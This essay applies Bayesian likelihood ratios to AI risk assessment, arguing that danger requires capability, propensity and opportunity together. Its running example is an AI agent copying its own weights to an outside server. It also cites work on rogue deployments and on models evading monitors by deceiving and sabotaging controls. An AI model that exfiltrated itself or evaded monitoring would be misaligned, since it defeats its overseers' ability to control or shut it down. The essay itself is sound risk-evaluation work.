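# Capability, propensity and opportunity: combining evidence when danger requires all three

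## The three conditions and the likelihood ratio

An AI system will cause a particular serious harm only if it is able to, tends to, and is in a situation that allows it. People who assess the risks of advanced AI systems call these conditions capability, propensity and opportunity, though the names vary. Developers and outside testers gather evidence on each by setting a system hard tasks to measure what it can do, staging situations to observe what it tends to do, and examining the permissions and monitoring around it. A single test usually bears on one condition, while a decision about release or use depends on all three. Combining the test results into a joint answer is a problem in probability, and most of the mistakes people make with it are ones statisticians already know well from criminal trials.

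An example of a harm will make the definitions concrete. A company runs an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out long tasks with software tools, to write and test code on the company's own computers. The harm is that the agent copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to an outside server, where nobody at the company could switch the copy off.

Capability (C) means that the system can carry out the harmful act if it tries, or if someone directs it to. Here the agent would have to locate the weights, move a very large set of files without corrupting them, and set up a machine to receive them. Propensity (P) means that the system tends to carry out the act in situations where it could. Opportunity (O) means that the system's access, tools, permissions and surroundings allow it to carry out the act. Here that means the agent's account can read the storage, a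 network route leads out, and no monitor stops the transfer. Danger (D) is the hypothesis that all three hold for the same harm at the same time.

If any one condition is missing, the weights do not get out. The agent may have the skill and the tendency, but the storage is on a network that its machine cannot reach. If it has the skill and an open route but lacks the tendency, it finishes the bug fix and stops, as most human engineers with access to valuable systems do. If it has the tendency and an open route but lacks the skill, it starts the copy and botches it, so that only a few useless fragments arrive. That attempt should alarm the company, since it is strong evidence of propensity and a later model may have the skill, but the harm has not happened.

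The definition also requires that the three conditions concern the same harm and hold at the same time. An agent that can write malicious code, tends to flatter its users and has access to the payroll system does not meet the definition on those grounds alone, because each condition relates to a different harm. The conditions can also hold at different times, as when an administrator closes the network route in March and a model upgrade adds the missing skill in June.

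Whether a lock keeps someone out depends on their skill as well as on the lock, so the line between capability and opportunity has to be defined. Here, skill at getting around a safeguard counts as capability, and the safeguard itself counts as part of opportunity.

### Where the triad comes from

Detectives have long asked whether a suspect had the means, the motive and the opportunity. Military analysts adopted this scheme to assess threats. Steinberg (2006), in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, writes that Little and Rogova, "following the tradition of forensic analysis", defined a threat as "a product of the capability, opportunity and intent" of agents. In his slides, capability covers design, materials, facilities, skills and delivery; opportunity covers access to the target and its weak points; and intent covers the agent's objectives and the targets it would like to hit.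 "Product" may be meant loosely, but the arithmetic sense fits, since a product is zero whenever one factor is zero.

A detective uses the three conditions to sort suspects after a crime, while a threat analyst uses them to forecast an act that hasn't happened and may have no culprit. *TANDI* (Holsopple, Yang and Sudit, 2006) falls between the two. It describes a program for defending computer networks that models an attacker's capability and opportunity separately, then combines them to infer intent. That inference is reasonable because the program starts from alerts about an attack already under way, so the attacker's hostility is hardly in doubt and the remaining question is where the attacker will go next. In simulations, the program predicted well when attacks were uncoordinated and involved no insider. An AI agent working inside a company is much closer to an insider, and nobody can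 infer its propensity from its access and skill.

Guidance on human insiders treats motivation separately for this reason. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the UK's National Protective Security Authority regards capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary precursors of malign behaviour. The paper compares that guidance with a case about an AI agent at a firm called RobotCorp. It finds that the case addresses capability and opportunity but says little about motivation, without which the scheming pathways may never materialise. Behavioural scientists use a similar framework for ordinary conduct, the COM-B model. As *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* describes it, a person needs the capability and opportunity to act, and enough motivation to outweigh the motivation to do something else. An AI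 agent's tendency to do harm in a given situation likewise depends partly on what other actions the situation encourages.

The words became standard in AI policy in 2025. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, states that judging how likely dangerous capabilities are to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use them. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It groups sources of risk under three headings: model capabilities, model propensities ("inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns"), and model affordances together with other sources. The third heading includes access to tools, the level of human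 oversight and the security of the infrastructure, so it corresponds roughly to opportunity.

The Code does not, however, make all three conditions necessary for danger. Its glossary defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to the risk "alone or in combination with other factors". That is sensible for a list of things to examine, but a provider who treated each item as a danger by itself would misread the list. Some readers do require the conditions together. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks cover what the Code requires, describes knowledge of software vulnerabilities as a risk when it is coupled with a propensity to use it destructively and a disregard for legal or ethical limits. Similarly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that a better capability score does not translate directly into harm, because harm also depends on human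 agents, particular targets and the surroundings.

Risk assessors now apply the detective's version of the three conditions to AI agents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models, sorted the evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given safeguards). The harm it assessed was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside four large developers plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Because the verdict depended on the version of the harm, the definition of danger has to specify which version it means.

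Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quantified a version of the triad in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Their factors are misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They scored 13 language models on 29 tasks and multiplied the three factor scores, reasoning that risk is high only when the factors coincide. The product correlated with how often models both completed a harmful objective and escaped a monitor in simulated scenarios, at 0.84 across models and 0.57 across individual model-scenario pairs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion.

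Each scenario combined one aspect of every factor, so the simulations have the same structure as the score that predicts them, and their agreement with it is weaker evidence about harms that arise in other ways. The factor scores are not probabilities, so multiplying them ranks models but does not give a chance of harm. Monitoring evasion is mostly something a model does (it notices that it is being observed, deceives, and sabotages controls), so under the ruling above much of it would count as capability or propensity, and the monitor itself would count under opportunity.

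### Whose propensity counts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who rated a category of dangerous capabilities that may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI systems, or system failure. Whose propensity matters is different in each case.

With a misaligned system, the tendency is the model's own, as when an agent copies its weights without being asked. In misuse, a person wants the harm and the model helps, so P requires both that some user with access intends the harm and that the model complies, either at once or after the user finds a wording that defeats its training to refuse. The probability of P is then the probability that someone makes the attempt multiplied by the probability that the model complies, given the attempt. For a product with millions of users, the first factor is close to one for many harms, so the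 probability of P depends mainly on the model's willingness. For a tool that a dozen vetted employees use, the employees' intentions matter much more.

The EU Code groups the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors with affordances and other sources of systemic risk, rather than with propensities. That makes sense in a document about models, since these actors' motives are not a property of the model. For a joint probability, the grouping matters less than making sure the assessor counts the user's intent exactly once.

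Plain failure involves no intent, but it can still reflect a propensity in the sense defined above, which requires only a tendency. An agent that regularly mistakes the live database for a test copy, for example, has a propensity to delete live data. Samwald and colleagues likewise list "lack of performance reliability" among propensities. Steinberg handles accidents by dropping intent from the model, which is simple but leaves out how often an accident tends to occur when it can.

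### Bayes' rule in odds form

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it would be more probable if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, divided by its probability given the alternative. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, who write about evidence in court, state the rule for using it. With H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given":

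Pr(H | E) / Pr(not H | E) = [Pr(H) / Pr(not H)] × [Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

Mortera and Dawid describe a murder on an island with 101 inhabitants. The killer left a trace of a characteristic that 4 people in 1,000 share. The police arrest an islander at random, and he turns out to have it. Before the match, his odds of guilt were 1 to 100. A match is certain if he is guilty and has probability 0.004 if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.004 = 250. The posterior odds are 250/100 = 2.5, a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. A prosecutor who mistook the probability of a match given innocence for the probability of innocence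 given a match would put the probability of guilt at 0.996. The two figures differ only because of the prior odds, which are low for a rare harm.

When more evidence arrives, the posterior odds from the first item become the prior odds for the next. The next likelihood ratio must then take the first item as given. There is one case in which the assessor may skip that step and multiply the separate ratios, namely when the items are conditionally independent: once a given state is fixed, one tells nothing more about the other. For two items and a state H this means

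Pr(E₁ and E₂ | H) = Pr(E₁ | H) × Pr(E₂ | H)

and the same equation must hold given the alternative.

Suppose the island trace also showed that the killer had blue eyes and fair hair, and the suspect has both. Suppose too, with invented numbers, that one innocent islander in ten has blue eyes and one in ten has fair hair. Each match alone then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If eye and hair colour are unrelated among the innocent, the combined likelihood ratio is 10 × 10 = 100. If the blue-eyed islanders are exactly the fair-haired ones, the second match follows from the first, and the combined ratio is still 10.

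Items of evidence are conditionally independent if they are unrelated once the state of the world is fixed, even if they are correlated overall. An eyewitness report and a fibre match, for example, tend to occur together across many cases because guilt produces both, but they can still be independent given guilt or given innocence. For danger, the state to fix is one particular combination of the three conditions, because "not dangerous" is a composite hypothesis that covers several combinations.

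The choice of hypotheses also changes the likelihood ratio. Mortera and Dawid describe a crime by two people, each of whom left a DNA trace, one on a pillow and one on a sheet. A suspect's DNA matches the trace on the pillow. If 4 people in 1,000 share that profile, the likelihood ratio against innocence is 250 for the hypothesis that he left the pillow stain, and 125 for the hypothesis that he was one of the two culprits. Both lead to the same posterior odds, because before the DNA evidence he was twice as likely to be one of the two culprits as to be the one who left the pillow stain. Anyone who quotes a likelihood ratio for danger therefore has to state which hypotheses it compares and use the prior odds for those hypotheses.

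### The running example

In the example of the agent and its weights, suppose that before any testing an evaluator puts the probability of capability at 0.5, of propensity at 0.1 and of opportunity at 0.4. These numbers are invented for illustration. The evaluator also treats the conditions as independent at the start, so learning about one would not change the probability of the others. The probability of danger is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2%, or odds of 1 to 49.

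Each of the three conditions either holds or fails, so there are eight combinations. The same multiplication gives the probabilities of the rest, using 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 for the absence of capability, propensity and opportunity.

| Capability | Propensity | Opportunity | Prior probability (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.02 | dangerous |
| yes | yes | no | 0.03 | not dangerous |
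| yes | no | yes | 0.18 | not dangerous |
| yes | no | no | 0.27 | not dangerous |
| no | yes | yes | 0.02 | not dangerous |
| no | yes | no | 0.03 | not dangerous |
| no | no | yes | 0.18 | not dangerous |
| no | no | no | 0.27 | not dangerous |

Only one of the eight combinations of the three conditions is dangerous, and its probability is 0.02. The other seven add up to 0.98 and have little in common beyond not being dangerous. In three of them the agent lacks just one condition, and those three have a combined probability of 0.23. Most of that, 0.18, is the probability of an agent that could copy its weights and has an open route but does not tend to copy them, which is nine times the probability of the dangerous agent.

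The four rows in which a condition holds sum to that condition's probability. For capability, the sum is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.18 + 0.27 = 0.5. The three starting probabilities do not generally determine the eight entries, however. The entries must sum to 1, so seven of them are free to vary, and the three probabilities determine all seven here only because the evaluator has assumed independence.

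## What evidence for one condition does to the whole

Suppose the evaluator now tests the agent's capability. She builds a replica of the company's storage in a sealed environment and tells the agent to copy the weights to a server she controls, and it succeeds. Say, again with invented numbers, an agent with the capability passes this test 80% of the time and an agent without it passes by luck 4% of the time. The likelihood ratio for capability, λ, is then 0.8/0.04 = 20, but the odds of danger rise by a factor of only 1.94.

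The calculation assumes that the result depends on capability alone. That is reasonable here because the evaluator ordered the copying and opened the route herself, so the agent's chance of passing does not depend on whether it would copy its weights unasked or whether it can reach the real storage. The chance of a pass is therefore 0.8 in the four combinations that include capability and 0.04 in the other four.

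A dangerous agent is capable by definition, so it passes with probability 0.8. A harmless agent has one of the seven remaining combinations of conditions. The three that include capability have a total probability of 0.03 + 0.18 + 0.27 = 0.48, and all seven have a total of 0.98, so the probability that a harmless agent is capable is r = Pr(C | not D) = 0.48/0.98 = 0.49. A harmless agent therefore passes with probability 0.49 × 0.8 + 0.51 × 0.04 = 0.412, which makes a dangerous agent 0.8/0.412 = 1.94 times as likely to pass.

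To get the general formula, write a for the probability of the evidence if the agent is capable and b for its probability if the agent is not. Then Pr(E | D) = a, and Pr(E | not D) = ar + b(1 − r). Dividing both by b, and putting λ for a/b, gives

Pr(E | D) / Pr(E | not D) = λ / (λr + 1 − r)

As λ grows, 1 − r becomes negligible beside λr, the two λs cancel, and the ratio approaches 1/r. For capability that is 2.04, so no capability result can multiply the odds of danger by more than that. A direct calculation confirms the figure. If the evaluator became certain that the agent was capable, the probability of danger would be 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. The odds began at 1 to 49, and 49/24 = 2.04. The limit exists because nearly half of the probability that the agent is harmless comes from cases where it is capable, and in those cases it would pass the test just as readily as a dangerous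 agent.

The same formula works for the other conditions, with r standing for the probability of the tested condition given no danger.

| Condition tested | Prior (invented) | r | Ceiling, 1/r | Ratio for danger if λ = 20 | Ratio for danger if λ = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.5 | 0.490 | 2.04 | 1.94 | 0.094 |
| Propensity | 0.1 | 0.082 | 12.25 | 7.84 | 0.054 |
| Opportunity | 0.4 | 0.388 | 2.58 | 2.39 | 0.079 |

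Evidence about propensity is worth about four times as much as equally strong evidence about capability, because the skill to copy weights is common among harmless agents and the tendency to do so is rare. When danger is improbable, r is close to the condition's prior, so the ceiling is roughly one divided by that prior. If an evaluator is already 95% sure of the capability and the other priors are unchanged, further capability tests can raise the odds of danger by at most a factor of 1.05.

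### Evidence against a condition

Evidence against a condition has no such limit. As λ falls towards zero, so does the ratio for danger, so an evaluator who refutes any one condition can rule out danger without examining the other two. The last column of the table shows results with λ = 1/20. The capability result cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 10.7, whereas an equally strong result in favour raises them by a factor of only 1.94.

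Some dilution remains on this side, since 10.7 is less than 20, but it is bounded. For very small λ the ratio for danger is about λ/(1 − r), so with r = 0.49 the evidence about danger is weaker than the evidence about capability by at most a factor of about two. The change in probability is not diluted. The probability of danger is the probability of capability multiplied by the probability of the other two conditions given capability, and a pure capability test changes only the first term. If the probability of capability falls to a tenth of its earlier value, so does the probability of danger.

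Because of this asymmetry, the test outcome that is weaker evidence about capability can be stronger evidence about danger. In the evaluator's test, a capable agent fails 20% of the time and an incapable one fails 96% of the time, so a failure has a λ of 0.2/0.96 = 0.21. It divides the odds of capability by 4.8, whereas a pass multiplies them by 20. But a failure changes the odds of danger more than a pass does: it divides them by 2.9, and a pass multiplies them by 1.94.

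In principle, evidence against one condition can bring the probability of danger arbitrarily close to zero, but a single failure on this test cannot. Capable agents fail it 20% of the time, so λ for a failure cannot be below 0.2. To rule out danger by showing that an agent lacks the capability, an evaluator needs a test that a capable agent would almost never fail.

### What an evaluator can report

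The ratio for danger depends on r, and r depends on the priors for conditions the test did not examine. Suppose a colleague agrees with the evaluator about capability but puts the probabilities of propensity and opportunity at 0.9 each (invented, like the others). For the colleague, the same pass has a ratio for danger of 4.96. For someone certain that the other two conditions hold, the ratio is 20, because danger is then equivalent to capability. None of them has made a mistake, since their ratios differ only because their priors do. So an evaluator who has tested only capability cannot report a single likelihood ratio for danger that holds for everyone, but she can report the ratio for capability.

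Forensic science divides the work in a similar way. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, describes the recommended practice, in which the expert gives a likelihood ratio for the evidence and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds. She works through an altered version of a real murder case, in which police found a zipper pull in the defendant's yard that was consistent with one missing from the victim's jacket. A shop had ordered 5 million such zippers for the state, but the ratio also depended on how many zippers of other kinds were around, which no one knew. Cuellar guesses 500 million, which gives a ratio of 101; a guess of 50 million would have given 11. She warns that such a guess lies outside the statistician's expertise. For a capability tester, r is the same kind of number, because it depends on judgements about the agent's tendencies and the company's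 security.

The capability report raises the probability of capability from 0.5 to 0.952. Multiplying that by 0.04, the probability of the other two conditions, gives a 3.8% probability of danger. Applying the report's likelihood ratio of 20 directly to the odds of danger would raise them from 1:49 to 20:49, which wrongly gives 29%.

Mortera and Dawid come closer to the opposite advice. They think that when lawyers can frame the hypotheses in several ways, it is more helpful for an expert to give the ratio for the question the court has to decide, which is whether the suspect is a culprit. By analogy, a tester should give the ratio for danger, since a release decision depends on danger. The analogy is imperfect because a capability tester usually has less information than the court. In their case of two culprits, the ratio for the court's question depends on how common the DNA profile is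 and on the number of culprits, both of which the court knows. The tester usually lacks the equivalent facts about propensity and opportunity. She can still help the decision-maker by giving the ratio for danger under several stated values of r, next to the ratio for capability.

Even the likelihood ratio for capability is partly a judgement. Cuellar notes an argument by Lund and Iyer that Bayesian reasoning does not support replacing one's own likelihood ratio with someone else's, and that experts should help their audience form their own. This is a reason for the evaluator to publish the 0.8 and 0.04 behind her ratio of 20 and explain how she estimated them, so that a reader who doubts either figure can replace it.

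### The law of likelihood and composite hypotheses

The trouble with r is an old one in statistics. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the "law of likelihood", the rule that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (Zhang, 2009) recounts that the statistician Richard Royall proposed treating a ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and 32 as strong. The law requires each hypothesis to give the evidence a definite probability. "Dangerous" gives a pass on the test a probability of 0.8. "Not dangerous" is a composite hypothesis, and the probability of a pass is 0.8 in three of its combinations and 0.04 in the other four. The figure of 0.412 is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the priors.

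The problem can be much worse than this. Titelbaum (2024) gives the example of general relativity. If the theory is false, it isn't clear what anyone should expect an experiment to show, because any other theory could be true, including one nobody has thought of. He adds that the problem is easier when the hypothesis belongs to a finite set of alternatives, one of which must be true. The eight combinations form such a set, so an evaluator can say what each one implies for a test and needs only the weights from elsewhere.

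Some statisticians and philosophers will not use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism as a family of views on which statisticians should say only whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and only where the likelihoods are objective. Edwards and Royall are prominent defenders, and Forster and Sober have also written on the view. Zhang reports that Royall objects to averaging because the choice of weights can be arbitrary, so the resulting ratio may not reflect the evidence alone. Royall recommends comparing individual members of the two hypotheses in pairs.

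Following that advice for the agent means reporting two results. The pass favours "dangerous" by 20 to 1 over each of the four combinations in which the agent is incapable. It does not favour "dangerous" over any of the three in which the agent is capable but harmless, where the ratio is exactly 1. This report needs no priors, and it shows that the test cannot distinguish a dangerous agent from a capable one that lacks the tendency or the access.

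A pairwise comparison also leaves the decision-maker's question unanswered. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a blog post attacking the law of likelihood, objects that such a comparison gives no evidence for or against either hypothesis taken singly. Royall accepts this, holding that observations cannot validly be interpreted as evidence about a single hypothesis. But a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its servers needs more than pairwise comparisons, and it can get more only by putting weights on the seven harmless combinations.

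Zhang tries to avoid the weights by comparing the best case of each hypothesis. In one of Royall's examples, 9 of 17 patients responded to a new treatment, and the question was whether its success rate exceeded the standard treatment's 20%. Royall would compare selected rates in pairs. Zhang compares the best-fitting rate above 20% with the best-fitting rate at or below it, and gets a likelihood ratio of 91 in favour of the new treatment.

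Zhang's rule makes the asymmetry especially stark when applied to danger. The best harmless explanation of a pass is a capable but harmless agent, which passes as often as a dangerous one, so the ratio is 1 and the pass is no evidence of danger. The best harmless explanation of a failure is an incapable agent, so the ratio for danger is the full 0.21. A safety evaluator should dislike this kind of caution, because the pass did raise the probability of danger, from 2% to 3.8%, and a method that records no change would ignore evidence for one of the conditions the harm requires.

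Zhang bases the rule on a requirement of logical consistency: evidence that supports a hypothesis over a rival must also support, over that rival, anything the hypothesis implies. Every dangerous agent is capable, so under his rule evidence can never favour "dangerous" over "capable", but with averages it can. A propensity result with λ = 20 is 6.9 times as probable if the agent is dangerous as it is if the agent is merely capable, because most capable agents lack the tendency. A Bayesian can answer that the ratio measures the change in the relative probability of the two hypotheses. The result raises the probability of danger from 2% to 13.8% and leaves capability at 50%, so "dangerous" has become more probable relative to "capable" but remains the less probable of the two. This breaks no logical rule as long as nobody takes the ratio to show which hypothesis to believe.

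### Irrelevant conjunction

Philosophers of science reached the same formula from a puzzle about scientific theories. On one traditional account, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis logically implies it. An observation that confirms a theory of gravity then also confirms that theory combined with any unrelated claim, such as one about the price of tea. This is the problem of irrelevant conjunction. The claim that something is dangerous is also a conjunction, and when the evidence is a capability test, the claims about propensity and opportunity are the added ones.

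Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, call an added claim irrelevant if the evidence is as probable given both the hypothesis and the claim as it is given the hypothesis alone. Propensity and opportunity are irrelevant in this sense to the result of a pure capability test. Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that evidence supporting the hypothesis then also supports the conjunction, but less strongly. The last step of their proof is the reciprocal of the formula for danger, with one over the ratio for the conjunction equal to r + (1 − r)/λ. Their definition allows the added claim to be correlated with the hypothesis, so the result holds even if more capable agents also tend to be more prone to the harm, and such a correlation changes only the value of r.

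Whether the conjunction gets less support depends on the measure of support. The table shows four measures for the running example, using the invented priors and test results of λ = 20 and λ = 1/20.

| Measure of support | Capability, λ = 20 | Danger, λ = 20 | Capability, λ = 1/20 | Danger, λ = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior divided by prior | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Posterior minus prior | +0.452 | +0.018 | −0.452 | −0.018 |
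| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.94 | 0.05 | 0.094 |
| Z (share of the possible change) | +0.905 | +0.018 | −0.905 | −0.905 |

Hawthorne and Fitelson's result fails if support is measured by dividing the posterior by the prior, as they acknowledge, because that measure gives capability and danger equal support. Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, objects that their solution depends on ruling out a measure with serious defenders. He also thinks there was never a problem to solve, because evidence for part of a conjunction does support the whole and the intuition to the contrary is wrong. For example, the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads is 1/4, and it rises to 1/2 once the first lands heads, although the first toss has no bearing on the second.

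Maher is right, and his point matters for safety because an evaluator who dismissed a capability result for not bearing on propensity would be making the error he describes. But he sets aside how much the evidence supports the whole, and a release decision depends on that. His own example shows the ceiling. Seeing the first head makes the first toss certain, but it moves the odds of two heads only from 1:3 to 1:1, a ratio of 3.

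In *Irrelevant Conjunction*, Crupi and Tentori (2010) imagine a scientist who adds irrelevant claims to a hypothesis after a bad result, to make the damage look smaller. This works if the evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which changes from 0.05 to 0.094 in the table. They prove that no standard measure both weakens the support for a hypothesis when irrelevant claims are added and keeps the evidence against it at full strength. An older measure that they favour, Z, does both. Z is the change in probability as a share of the distance to 1 if the probability rises, or to 0 if it falls.

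One reply, which Crupi and Tentori credit to Fitelson, is that padding a hypothesis with extra conditions dilutes evidence both for and against it. They answer that this cannot hold at the extreme, because evidence that refutes a hypothesis refutes every conjunction containing it just as completely. The choice of confirmation measure affects only how an evaluator describes a result. Bayes' rule in odds form uses the likelihood ratio, so the posterior is the same whichever measure she prefers. Padding the definition of danger with extra conditions also cannot make danger more probable, since a conjunction can never be more probable than any of its parts.

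Maher cites a proof by Rudolf Carnap that evidence can support a conjunction without supporting either part. Suppose a finding about the agent's training shows that the tendency to copy weights arises only in agents that also have the skill, but does not change the probability of any single condition. The probability that the agent has both capability and propensity then rises from 0.05 to 0.1, and the probability of danger doubles to 4%. A report on each condition separately would miss this, because the likelihood ratios for capability and propensity are both 1.

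## Several signs of one condition, or one sign of each

Suppose the evaluator can run three tests before the company decides on release. Each is as strong as her capability test, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20 for the condition tested. She can use all three on one condition or one on each. Assume that each result depends only on its own condition, that the results are conditionally independent given the combination of conditions, and that all three are positive. With the invented priors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the probability of danger starts at 2%.

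If all three tests concern capability, their ratios multiply to 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. The odds of capability go from 1:1 to 8,000:1, which is a probability of 0.9999. The other two conditions keep their joint probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the probability of danger rises to 4.0%. The first pass alone raises it to 3.8%, and the next two add only 0.2 percentage points.

If all three signs concern propensity, the odds of propensity rise from 1:9 to 8,000:9, a probability of 0.9989. The joint probability of capability and opportunity stays at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the probability of danger rises to 20.0%.

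With one test on each condition, the odds become 20:1 for capability (probability 0.952), 20:9 for propensity (0.690) and 40:3 for opportunity (0.930). The product of the three probabilities is 0.611.

| Positive results (each with a ratio of 20) | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (invented priors) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Three on capability | 0.9999 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0% |
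| Three on opportunity | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9998 | 5.0% |
| Three on propensity | 0.5 | 0.9989 | 0.4 | 20.0% |
| One on each | 0.952 | 0.690 | 0.930 | 61.1% |

Repeated tests of one condition can at best make that condition certain, and the doubt about the other two remains. One result on each condition reduces the doubt about all three while it is still large enough for the evidence to matter.

### Two ways to multiply wrongly

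It is a mistake to multiply the three ratios and apply the product directly to the odds of danger, because each ratio is for a single condition. Doing so gives odds of 8,000 × 1/49, or 163 to 1, a probability of 99.4%. The same mistake gave 29% for one capability result. The method ignores which condition each result concerns, so it gives 99.4% for every row of the table that has three results. It also makes danger more probable than propensity, which has a probability of 69%, even though every dangerous agent has the propensity.

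A more careful evaluator first converts each result into its own ratio for danger, which gives 1.94 for capability, 7.84 for propensity and 2.39 for opportunity. Multiplying those gives 36.4, odds of 0.74 to 1, and a probability of 42.6%. This is too low, because the probability is only 4.8% that the agent lacks capability, 31.0% that it lacks propensity and 7.0% that it lacks opportunity. The probability that it lacks at least one of the three is at most the sum of these, 42.8%, so the probability of danger is at least 57.2%.

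Each of the three ratios is correct if its result arrives first, but multiplying them is wrong because the results are not conditionally independent given "not dangerous". The conditions are independent across all agents, but they are negatively related among harmless agents, since a harmless agent that has two of them must lack the third. In a group of 1,000 agents that matches the priors, 980 are harmless, and 49% of those are capable. Eighty of the harmless agents have the propensity, and only 30 of those, or 37.5%, are capable. None of the harmless agents with both the propensity and an open route is capable.

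A harmless agent that gives a positive propensity result is therefore less likely than other harmless agents to pass the capability test. If all three tests have the capability test's pass rates (0.8 when the condition holds and 0.04 when it does not), a harmless agent produces all three positive results 0.67% of the time, not the 1.4% found by multiplying the separate rates. A dangerous agent produces them 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, so the correct ratio for the three together is 77, about twice the 36.4 that multiplying gives.

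Taking the results one at a time shows where the missing factor comes from.

| Result, in order of arrival | Ratio for danger if it came first | Ratio for danger given the earlier results | Danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.94 | 1.94 | 3.8% |
| Propensity | 7.84 | 9.00 | 26.3% |
| Opportunity | 2.39 | 4.41 | 61.1% |
| Product | 36.4 | 77.0 | |

The ceiling for opportunity starts at 2.58. Once the evaluator has good evidence of capability and propensity, a harmless agent most likely lacks opportunity or propensity. Opportunity is therefore rarer among harmless agents than before, and its ceiling rises to 5.37. The order of the results changes the individual ratios but not their product.

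Repeated results on one condition have the opposite effect. After one pass on the capability test, there is a 95% chance that an agent is capable even if it is harmless, so the ceiling for capability falls from 2.04 to 1.05. The three passes have ratios for danger of 1.94, 1.05 and 1.002. Using 1.94 for all three would put the probability of danger at 13.0%, more than three times the 4% it would be if capability were certain. The same mistake with three propensity results gives 90.8%, where the correct figure is 20.0%. Multiplying the ratios for danger that each result would have alone therefore overstates the probability of danger when the results concern one condition and understates it when they concern different ones.

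### Combine within each condition, then across

The way to avoid both errors is to combine the evidence within each condition first. The evaluator multiplies the ratios of all the results that bear on capability, applies the product to the prior odds of capability, and converts the answer to a probability. She does the same for propensity and opportunity, and only then multiplies the three probabilities. Writing E with a subscript for the evidence on each condition:

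Pr(D | all evidence) = Pr(C | E_C) × Pr(P | E_P) × Pr(O | E_O)

The rule is exact, as reweighting the eight combinations confirms. Each positive result multiplies by 20 the weight of every combination that includes its condition and leaves the others unchanged. With one positive result on each condition, the weight of the dangerous combination rises from 0.02 to 0.02 × 8,000 = 160. The total weight of all eight is (0.5 × 20 + 0.5) × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9) × (0.4 × 20 + 0.6) = 261.87, so the probability of the dangerous combination is 160/261.87, or 61.1%. The total splits into three factors because the priors are independent and each result bears on only one condition. If either assumption fails, the evaluator has to reweight the eight combinations directly.

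Under the same rule, a fourth test would help most if it measured propensity, the condition still most in doubt. A second positive result on propensity would raise the probability of danger from 61.1% to 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for a second positive result on opportunity and 64.0% for one on capability.

For the same reason, one sign of each condition is not always the best use of three tests. Suppose, with new invented priors, that the company thinks capability is 95% probable, opportunity 90% and propensity only 10%. One positive result on each condition raises the probability of danger to 68.4%, while three positive results on propensity raise it to 85.4%. Spreading the evidence helps so much in the running example because all three conditions start in doubt.

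Results that point in different directions also need to be recorded under the condition each one tests. If one capability test counts for capability by 20 to 1 and another counts against it by 20 to 1, they cancel and the probability of danger stays at 2%. If the capability and propensity results are positive but an equally strong result counts against opportunity, the probability ends at 2.1%. That is almost the same number, but the evaluator has learned that the agent probably has the skill and the tendency, and that the company is now relying on the agent's lack of opportunity.

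*An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, by Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, describes a military system that similarly combines the signs of each condition before judging how threatening an approaching aircraft is. Evasive manoeuvres, jamming, an active fire-control radar, political tension and signs that the aircraft is not friendly all feed a score for hostile intent, from 0 to 6. Weapon range and the imminence of an attack feed a score for capability, from 0 to 4. The threat assessment depends directly on only those two scores. The system uses belief functions, which are related to probabilities but can leave some belief uncommitted. Combining all 13 variables at once had not finished after 48 hours on their computer, whereas a mathematically equivalent local method, which combines a few variables at a time, took 3 to 5 seconds. Working locally also saves time with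 ordinary probabilities.

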